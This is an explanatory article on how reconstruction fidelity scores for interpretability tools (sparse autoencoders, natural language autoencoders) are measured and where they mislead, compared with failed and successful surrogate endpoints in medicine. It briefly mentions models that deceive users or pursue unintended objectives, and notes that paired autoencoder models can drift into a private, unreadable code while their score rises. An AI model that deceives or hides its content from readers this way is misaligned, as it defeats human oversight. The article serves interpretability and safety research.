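# When reconstruction fidelity predicts the usefulness of interpretability tools for AI safety tasks

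## How reconstruction fidelity is measured

Reconstruction fidelity measures how closely an interpretability tool can rebuild a language model's internal activity from a simpler version of it. The tool converts the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer into a form a person can inspect, then rebuilds the original numbers from that form. Researchers train some of the most widely used tools to maximise fidelity, and then rank the finished tools by it.

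People who work on AI safety hope to use interpretability tools to tell from a model's internals whether it is deceiving a user or pursuing an objective its developers never intended, and to change its behaviour if so. Testing a tool on those tasks is slow, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. A reconstruction score is quick to compute, so it serves as what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters. How far anyone should trust reconstruction scores depends first on what they measure. There are several, and they don't always give consistent results.

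### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still like to use in experiments, and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the work on reconstruction concerns the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to before the model predicts the next token. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, a particular weighted mix of the entries.

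A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a concept in a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for activations x from one group and low for those from the other. Because a probe needs labels, its user has to know beforehand what to look for.

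Steering goes the other way, from the direction to the behaviour. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets how hard to push. A positive α strengthens whatever d stands for and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, give an everyday case: a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the team found a strongly active direction for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the stray Chinese.

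### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network that copies an activation from its input to its output, with a restriction in the middle that forces it to represent the activation in few terms.

The first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The vector z is much longer than x, often 16 times or more, but nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

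x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one direction, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. A latent is one such direction together with its activity on a given input. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses the word "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts the language model itself may use, which people often call features. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

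In the original recipe, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, multiplied by λ. This penalty also shrinks the entries that should be active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = ½, so the SAE finds the right direction but only half the correct strength.

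Later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses the TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of z and drops the penalty. This leaves squared error as the main training loss and lets the researcher set L0 directly. The Gemma Scope SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size. All these versions are trained to reconstruct activations, and researchers check only afterwards whether the latents mean anything to a person, usually by reading the passages on which each latent is active.

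### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a piece of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It pairs two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a token, and writes a few short snippets describing it. The reconstructor reads only that text and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average of

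‖h − AR(t)‖²

where h is the activation, t is the verbalizer's text and AR(t) is what the reconstructor makes of it.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the target vector from the text. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled text and the error can't flow back through it directly. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

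Both models first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this warm start, the pair typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations (a measure defined below), rising to 60–80% by the end of training. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

This comparison uses activations scaled to unit length. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore writes the objective as one minus the cosine of the angle between the activation and its copy. For unit vectors, the squared distance is exactly twice that value, so the two objectives are equivalent, and neither depends on the original vector's length.

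The objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's content. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start, plus a penalty that discourages drift in the verbalizer's writing, to keep the descriptions in plain English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The tool became less useful despite its higher fidelity, because its whole appeal is that people can read the descriptions.

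### Scoring the copy

The most direct score is the training loss itself, the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

On its own an MSE of, say, 40 means little, because the typical size of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial tool that always outputs the average activation x̄. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

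FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than the trivial tool's. NLA papers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus FVU.

FVU has a weakness that comes from the word "variance". Directions in which activations vary a lot count for more, and in many language models a single direction varies enormously. The cause is what researchers call massive activations, a few entries that take huge values on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models one direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance. If w is that direction's share, then

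FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

An SAE copies the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the reported error, which is roughly the error on everything else multiplied by the small factor 1 − w. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The overall figure understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

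How much this matters for published SAEs depends on preprocessing. The gap was small for the original Gemma Scope and for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twofold for the median SAE in Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025. OpenAI's SAEs show a small gap because each activation is rescaled before both training and scoring. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs on unscaled activations, the gap grew from a factor of 1.03 to 10.9. The Qwen-Scope SAEs were trained without activations of extreme size. Their median gap was a factor of about 99 when the test included those activations and about 1.03 when it excluded them, which removed only around 0.8% of activations. FVU figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

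### Scoring the model's behaviour

The other family of scores ignores the distance between vectors and looks at what the model does with the copy. The researcher runs the language model, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, and lets the remaining layers carry on. The model's prediction loss (the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next) then goes up. The raw increase, or delta loss, is

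delta loss = L(reconstruction) − L(intact)

Many papers put this on a scale from 0 to 100%, using the damage from deleting the activation altogether as the zero point:

loss recovered = 1 − [L(reconstruction) − L(intact)] / [L(zeroed) − L(intact)]

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 when intact, 12.0 with the activation set to zero, and 2.6 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 and zeroing the activation raises it by 9.6, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/9.6, or about 98%.

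This score is high partly because the baseline is so poor. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so the model with the zeroed activation does worse than uniform guessing. A far cruder copy, with a loss of 3.4, would still score about 90%, even though it would cut the probability of the correct token by almost two-thirds on (geometric) average. The baseline also depends on where in the network the activation is zeroed. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing the output of a single component inside a layer removes only a small contribution. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 3.4 in the example, the first copy, which added 0.2 to the loss, would have scored 80%.

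In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. They reported in a footnote that its loss recovered was 98.2%. In the main text, they reported that a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in would need only about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so near the bottom of the curve a small rise in loss is equivalent to a very large reduction in training compute. A safety team would presumably care about abilities that only appear near the bottom of that curve, so the 10% figure is more informative for them. It is also harder to obtain, since it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, which outsiders seldom have.

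More recent results show how little the percentage can vary near its maximum. In one comparison, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cut the training data from 500 million tokens to a random 5 million, and loss recovered fell only from 0.997 to 0.995. Those SAEs used about 1,700 to 1,900 latents per token, far more than usual, which makes accurate reconstruction easy. Even so, a score that barely changes when 99% of the training data is removed can't do much to separate a good SAE from a mediocre one.

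Delta loss avoids the inflated baseline, but it also depends on where in the network the SAE sits. Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the outputs of single components, while FVU was roughly the same for both. They guess that a small error in the residual stream greatly increases the loss because every later layer takes input from it.

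### When the scores disagree

The disagreement is sharper when researchers stop training on squared error. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) argues that MSE is the wrong target because part of an activation can be large but hardly affect the model's output, and an SAE will still use latents to represent it. The paper's end-to-end SAEs are trained without a reconstruction loss at their own layer. Instead, training runs the model's remaining layers on the SAE's output and penalises the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the resulting next-token predictions and the original ones. A second version also penalises squared error in the activations of all later layers.

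The comparison below is for GPT-2 small at layer 6, with three SAEs picked to do similar damage to the model's predictions.

| What the SAE trains on | L0 | Delta loss | Squared error at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at its own layer | 69.4 | 0.145 | Low |
| Output predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much higher |
| Output predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | Close to the first |

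The purely end-to-end SAE does best on delta loss, matching an ordinary SAE with only 40% of the active latents, but it has the highest squared error of the three. Braun and colleagues read the high error as a sign that the model may be reaching the same predictions through different computations in its later layers. They also found that two such SAEs with different random starting points learned quite different latents, which suggests that many unrelated dictionaries can produce the same output. This makes it harder to tell what the original model was computing. The second end-to-end version largely fixes both problems. Both versions take two to three and a half times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

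Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, later got most of the benefit of end-to-end training with much less compute, by training on squared error and switching to a mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the added loss by 20–50%. Adding a rank-2 adapter, a very small correction, to a finished SAE gave over half of that improvement. A good part of the gap in delta loss between two SAEs may therefore come from a small, easily corrected error and have little to do with which latents they contain.

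The two scores are still related. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, MSE and delta loss followed a clean power law and fell together. But TopK SAEs had lower delta loss than other designs at the same MSE, and the relation could break when the researchers changed the number of active latents after training. Either score is therefore a fair guide to the other within one family of SAEs, but it may not be across families or after a change of training objective.

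### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

Any of these scores improves if the SAE can use more latents at once, so a fidelity score means little without its L0. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different levels of sparsity and plot fidelity against L0. The curve through the best results is called the sparsity–fidelity frontier. A new design counts as an advance if it achieves higher fidelity than the old one at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their gated design needed half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. A small blind test with human raters was inconclusive about whether its latents were easier to interpret.

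*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off as having dominated SAE development. Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model to check an SAE against. Measuring the trade-off requires neither such a list nor labelled data, only ordinary text and some computing time. SAEs are also trained on nearly the same objective, so every improvement in training shows up in the measurement. The alternatives at the time each covered one narrow aspect of quality, so the trade-off became the default measure.

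Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, which is a concern when a fidelity measure is also the training target. Braun and colleagues raise this objection against their own method. They reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so optimising for that directly is fair. This reply is somewhat convincing for delta loss and less so for MSE, and it doesn't address the frontier's behaviour at the extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible score, but explain nothing. Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but the example implies that a wider dictionary has a better curve partly because it has more entries to choose from. Karvonen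 and colleagues found that gains on the frontier do not reliably improve scores on practical tasks, and call such gains "necessary but not sufficient".

NLAs are limited by the length of the description, which is under 500 tokens, and have no L0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues track FVE during training, and it rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Comparing an NLA's FVE of 0.7 with an SAE's 0.9 would be a mistake because the two have different bottlenecks and often scale their activations differently.

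Practice has changed less since 2024 than one might expect from the criticism. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, still plot delta loss and FVU against L0. They train on squared error and finish only a few of their SAEs with a short period of end-to-end training. They also repeat, almost word for word, the first Gemma Scope paper's statement that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), a study of a small model that plays the board game Othello, used an equal-weight average of four scores to find the best settings for each of eight SAE designs. Two of the scores compare latents with the actual state of the board, a kind of comparison that is rarely possible for a language model. The other two are variance explained and loss recovered, which still uses a zeroed activation as its baseline.

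## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and how they have failed

For decades, medical researchers have used surrogate endpoints, which are cheaper to measure than the outcomes they stand in for. Some large trials have checked a surrogate against the actual outcome, and a few of those trials went badly enough to change how doctors think about relying on surrogates.

A true endpoint is the outcome that matters to patients, usually how they feel, how well they function or how long they live. The cancer patients in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* consistently named survival and quality of life. Researchers choose a surrogate they expect to predict a treatment's effect on the true endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists typical pairs, such as blood pressure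 as a surrogate for strokes and heart disease, or tumour response for survival.

Researchers use surrogate endpoints mostly for practical reasons. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point to fewer patients, shorter follow-up and lower cost. Few patients have a stroke in any one year, so a trial that counts strokes may need thousands of people for several years, while every patient can supply a blood pressure reading within weeks. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition. Surrogate trials measure benefit only indirectly, and as Manyara and colleagues point out, small, short trials also give less information about harms.

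### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors came to treat these beats. They can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the circulation, so a drug that suppresses them should prevent sudden death. Survivors with many extra beats died more often than others, and by the 1980s doctors were prescribing such drugs widely.

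The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Patients were randomly assigned to treatment only if a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so every patient assigned had already improved on the surrogate endpoint. Of these patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo.

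NEJM Clinician (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. The organisers stopped both drugs early.

Fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common with and without the drugs, so there were no milder warning signs. A doctor watching a single patient would have seen a steadier heartbeat and, in some cases, a sudden death, which heart attack survivors can suffer without the drugs too. The investigators could detect the harm only by counting deaths and comparing them with a placebo group, and even then they couldn't identify the mechanism.

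People usually conclude from this case that a plausible mechanism is no substitute for a trial. The philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees and sees it as a case of massive sponsorship bias by drug companies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from a narrow group of high-risk heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

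### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol in their blood tend to have fewer heart attacks, and people with more low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol tend to have more. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL. Blocking CETP raises HDL and lowers LDL, so a CETP inhibitor looked like a way to improve both levels. In early studies, the inhibitor torcetrapib raised HDL by 60–100% and lowered LDL by up to 20%, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

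The manufacturer then paid for ILLUMINATE, a trial that measured the true endpoint. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, randomly assigned 15,067 patients to atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. They planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years.

| Measure | Result with torcetrapib |
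|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol after 12 months | Up 72.1% from baseline |
| LDL cholesterol after 12 months | Down 24.9% from baseline |
| Rate of major cardiovascular events | 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone |
| Rate of death from any cause | 58% higher than with atorvastatin alone |

The investigators halted the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the death rate ran from 14% to 119%, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose, but uncertain by how much.

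Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* attributes these changes to an action of the drug that doesn't involve CETP. The drug raises blood pressure even in rats, which don't make CETP. Higher blood pressure doesn't easily explain the deaths, though, because patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). A post hoc analysis found more deaths among torcetrapib patients with larger falls in potassium, which fits the aldosterone explanation. Barter and colleagues left open the possibility that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

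A side effect probably doesn't fully explain the extra deaths. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that if the cholesterol changes had protected patients as expected, the side effect must have been harmful enough to cancel that protection and also cause the extra deaths. The article's arithmetic is rough because it simply adds percentages, but it also cites better evidence. Dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, didn't raise blood pressure and still didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths. Raising HDL this way probably does little good, whatever the drug's other effects.

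### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

CAST and ILLUMINATE are famous because their surrogates failed, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Cancer drugs provide something closer to a success rate. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate it considers reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials.

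The initial evidence is often limited. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. In 84% of the original trials, the main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer decreases by a set amount. The median trial had 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group.

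The most recent count of survival results, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), followed 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 until late 2024, which gave each at least four years to produce survival data. It found a survival benefit for 27 (30%) and none for 30 (33%). The effect on survival is unknown for the other 33 (37%), often because the trials had no comparison group or the data were still immature. Among approvals with a known result, slightly fewer than half helped patients live longer. Even regular approval doesn't establish a survival benefit, because the FDA converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval and only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

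A drug can be worth taking without prolonging life if patients feel better on it, but evidence of this is scarce. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' study reported quality of life, and 14 of those found a benefit. A 2024 study in JAMA found a benefit in either survival or quality of life for 43% of 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up, a result covered in Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024).

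These counts somewhat understate how reliable the surrogates are, because patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer worsens, which can hide a real survival benefit. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes in ordinary practice and found that most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied did better than existing treatments for solid tumours. But three of its four authors work at the drug company Genentech, and comparisons without random assignment can mislead, because the patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't.

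A success rate also doesn't measure how large each success is. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access to the 90 approvals gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, 68% of them from three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer. Four approvals appear to have shortened lives. Response rates and similar measures are only weakly to moderately associated with survival, so they can help find promising drugs but can't show which of those drugs will prolong life.

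### Why viral load works in HIV

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in a millilitre of blood. Since the late 1990s, regulators have accepted reductions in viral load as grounds for approving HIV drugs, including for full approval. Companies no longer have to wait for patients to develop AIDS or die, so effective drugs have reached patients years sooner.

Viral load is a good surrogate for several reasons. HIV does its damage by multiplying and destroying CD4 cells, which coordinate the immune system, and the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Viral load therefore measures both the cause of the disease and what the treatment is designed to change, which leaves few ways for viral load and the patient's health to diverge. The drugs' effect on viral load is also large and lasting, since combinations of them can keep the virus below detectable levels for years.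 Researchers also had evidence from trials of many drugs, in which larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load generally went with fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths.

CD4 count, an earlier surrogate endpoint for HIV treatment, did worse. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, compared immediate zidovudine treatment with treatment deferred until symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment raised patients' CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92% in the immediate group and 94% in the deferred group, a difference that chance could easily explain. A brief fall in viral load would also have been misleading, because HIV soon becomes resistant to zidovudine when the drug is used alone. Regulators now use sustained viral suppression, measured over months, as the surrogate.

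Imatinib is a similar case in cancer medicine, and Naci and colleagues name it as a success of accelerated approval. It blocks the abnormal protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, so when the cells carrying that abnormality disappear, it is a sign that the drug is acting on the cause. Even surrogates this good measure only the intended effect. An HIV drug can suppress the virus and still damage the kidneys, so doctors have to check for that separately.

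### Three causal routes to failure

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained surrogate failures by drawing the causal paths between a disease, a treatment, a surrogate and the true endpoint. *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* gives a later version of their analysis. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes a change in".

**The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome.**

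disease → surrogate
disease → death
treatment → surrogate

The disease both changes the surrogate and kills patients, so the surrogate and death are correlated in untreated people. But the surrogate doesn't cause death, so improving it does nothing for survival. HDL is probably this kind of surrogate, given the result for dalcetrapib. Low HDL may be more a sign of poor metabolic health than a cause of heart attacks. Extra heartbeats might also be mainly a sign of damaged heart muscle, but we can't tell from CAST because the drugs themselves did so much harm.

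**The surrogate is on only one of several paths.**

disease → surrogate → death
disease → another process → death
treatment → surrogate

Improving a surrogate that contributes to the outcome may help, but the patient can still die from another process that the treatment doesn't affect. Response rates in cancer plausibly fail this way, since a drug can shrink the tumours that show up on a scan while cancer cells elsewhere survive and spread. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* warns that such biological explanations are speculative because the trial data can't confirm them. A surrogate may also have only a weak effect on the outcome. As *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* notes, researchers often don't know how much a surrogate must change, or for how long, before patients notice any benefit.

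**The treatment reaches the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate.**

treatment → surrogate → survival
treatment → side effect → death

CAST is the clearest example of drugs causing harm through an effect the surrogate didn't capture. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, yet deaths from arrhythmia were more than two and a half times as common as on placebo. Because patients were assigned to treatment at random, the drugs are by far the most likely cause of the extra deaths, and they must have acted through something other than the beats they suppressed. Torcetrapib probably also caused harm through an effect unrelated to cholesterol, possibly on aldosterone. It therefore seems to have failed both because the surrogate had little influence on the outcome and because the drug had a harmful side effect.

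If a surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome, researchers should stop using it as a target. If it is on one of several paths, it can still help them choose drugs to test further. It is harder to guard against a drug that affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate. This depends on the drug, so even a surrogate with a long record of success can fail for a new drug that works differently from the old ones.

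### A correlate is not yet a surrogate

Fleming and DeMets warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A marker is a correlate of an outcome if patients with better readings tend to have better outcomes. For the marker to be a surrogate, a treatment's effect on it must also predict that treatment's effect on the outcome.

A hypothetical example shows how a drug can improve a marker that predicts survival and still shorten patients' lives. Suppose untreated patients survive for exactly 2 months per point on some blood marker, and their average reading is 10, so they live for 20 months on average. A drug raises the average reading to 20, but its toxicity shortens every patient's survival by 30 months. Treated patients then live for 2 × 20 − 30 = 10 months on average. The marker predicts survival perfectly within each group, but the drug doubles the average reading and halves average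 survival. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

Real cases are less extreme, but *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually predict the outcome when researchers compare patients and less often when they compare treatments. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace formal criteria for distinguishing surrogates from correlates to the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. Researchers can establish a correlate from the records of ordinary patients, but to establish a surrogate they generally need trials of several treatments that measured both the marker and the outcome, which is the slow and expensive work that surrogates were meant to avoid.

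## Criteria for validating a surrogate

Statisticians have proposed several formal criteria for deciding whether a correlate can serve as a surrogate. Each has a serious weakness, and the approach most researchers now prefer needs results from many trials. In the formulas below, Z is the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. On average, the treatment changes S by α and T by β.

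### Prentice's criteria

Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) starts from hypothesis tests. S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. Roughly, a drug should change S when it changes T, and only then. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, list four conditions for checking this in practice:

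- The treatment changes the surrogate (α ≠ 0).
- The treatment changes the true endpoint (β ≠ 0).
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint.

The last condition is the demanding one. In symbols it is

T ⊥ Z | S

which means that T is independent of Z given S. Two patients with the same reading should have the same prospects, whichever treatment they received. Researchers check this by fitting the regression

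T = constant + β_S Z + γS + error

where β_S is the treatment effect that remains after accounting for the surrogate. It should be zero. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 4 points and prolongs survival by 10 months, and patients on the same treatment live 2 months longer for each extra point. The marker then accounts for 2 × 4 = 8 of the 10 months, so β_S is 2 and the marker fails.

The main objection is that no trial can confirm the condition. A regression may find no remaining treatment effect because the trial had too few patients to detect one. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that researchers can use the criteria to reject a poor surrogate but never to validate a good one. Molenberghs and colleagues add that researchers can't use trials in which the treatment had no significant effect, even though a drug that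 changes neither the surrogate nor the true outcome is consistent with the surrogate being good.

Even a larger trial can be biased, because patients' readings are taken after treatment. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but patients who later have the same reading can still differ between groups. If the drug raises the marker, a treated patient with a low reading may well be sicker than an untreated patient with the same reading. Wolfson and Henn (2014) note in *Hard, harder, hardest* that this bias is difficult to adjust for, since researchers often understand a new marker too poorly to know which other variables matter. Manyara and colleagues describe Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

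### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree, the proportion explained:

PE = (β − β_S) / β

For the drug above, PE is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. A perfect surrogate would have a PE of 100%, but in practice researchers would accept a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for its PE was high enough.

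PE can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it is not really a proportion. For the toxic drug in the previous section's example, the total effect β is −10 months and the remaining effect β_S, from toxicity alone, is −30 months, so PE is −200%. PE exceeds 100% when accounting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect.

It is also hard to estimate. MacCormick and colleagues report that its confidence interval is wide unless the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is more than about four standard errors from zero. Few trials find an effect that clear. The estimate is even less stable when the treatment and surrogate are closely linked, as one would expect with a good surrogate.

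In 1998 Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs proposed two separate quantities instead. The adjusted association is the correlation between S and T among patients on the same treatment. The relative effect is

RE = β / α

or 2.5 months per point for the first drug. If RE were the same for every drug, one that raised the marker by 6 points would add 15 months. But a single trial supplies a single ratio and can't show whether the ratio holds for other drugs.

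### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin took a different approach in 2002, based on what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Let S(1) be the patient's marker reading with the drug and S(0) the reading without it. If the marker is either low or high, patients fall into four groups, called principal strata: those whose reading is low either way, those whose reading is high either way, those whose reading the drug raises, and those whose reading it lowers. Each patient belongs to a stratum before treatment starts, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is as fair as the original randomisation.

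For an outcome such as death, Wolfson and Henn write the risk under treatment z in a given stratum as

R_z(s₀, s₁) = P(T(z) = 1 | S(0) = s₀, S(1) = s₁)

where T(z) = 1 means that the patient would die under treatment z. A good surrogate must satisfy two conditions:

- Causal necessity: R₁ = R₀ whenever s₁ = s₀. The drug has no effect on the risk of patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged.
- Causal sufficiency: for some constant C ≥ 0, R₁ ≠ R₀ whenever |s₁ − s₀| > C. A large enough change in the surrogate always comes with some change in risk.

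Stratifying patients by S(0) and S(1), their surrogate readings without and with treatment, avoids the bias in Prentice's regression, but nobody can observe both readings in the same patient. A treated patient with a high reading might have had a high reading anyway, so researchers don't know which stratum that patient belongs to. If the marker is a breakdown product of the drug, every untreated patient has a reading of zero, so S(1) alone identifies the stratum. Researchers can then estimate the risk with the drug in each stratum, but not the risk without it, because they don't know what the untreated patients' readings would have been on the drug. They have to fill the gap with assumptions they can't test. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that even infinitely many randomised trials could not reveal how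 a treatment's effects on surrogate and outcome are related in individual patients.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

The approach that Buyse, Molenberghs and others introduced in 2000 uses average effects, which trials can estimate. It requires a meta-analysis, a joint analysis of several trials that measured both endpoints. For trial i, the model is

S = μ_Si + α_i Z + ε_S
T = μ_Ti + β_i Z + ε_T

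Each trial has its own effects α_i and β_i, and the ε terms are what remains for each patient after accounting for the trial and the treatment. Two separate measures follow:

R²_indiv = squared correlation of ε_S and ε_T across patients
R²_trial = squared correlation of α_i and β_i across trials

R²_indiv, the individual-level association, measures how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. R²_trial, the trial-level association, measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. (A fuller version of R²_trial also uses each trial's average surrogate reading without the new treatment.) Judging a new drug by a surrogate requires the trial-level association.

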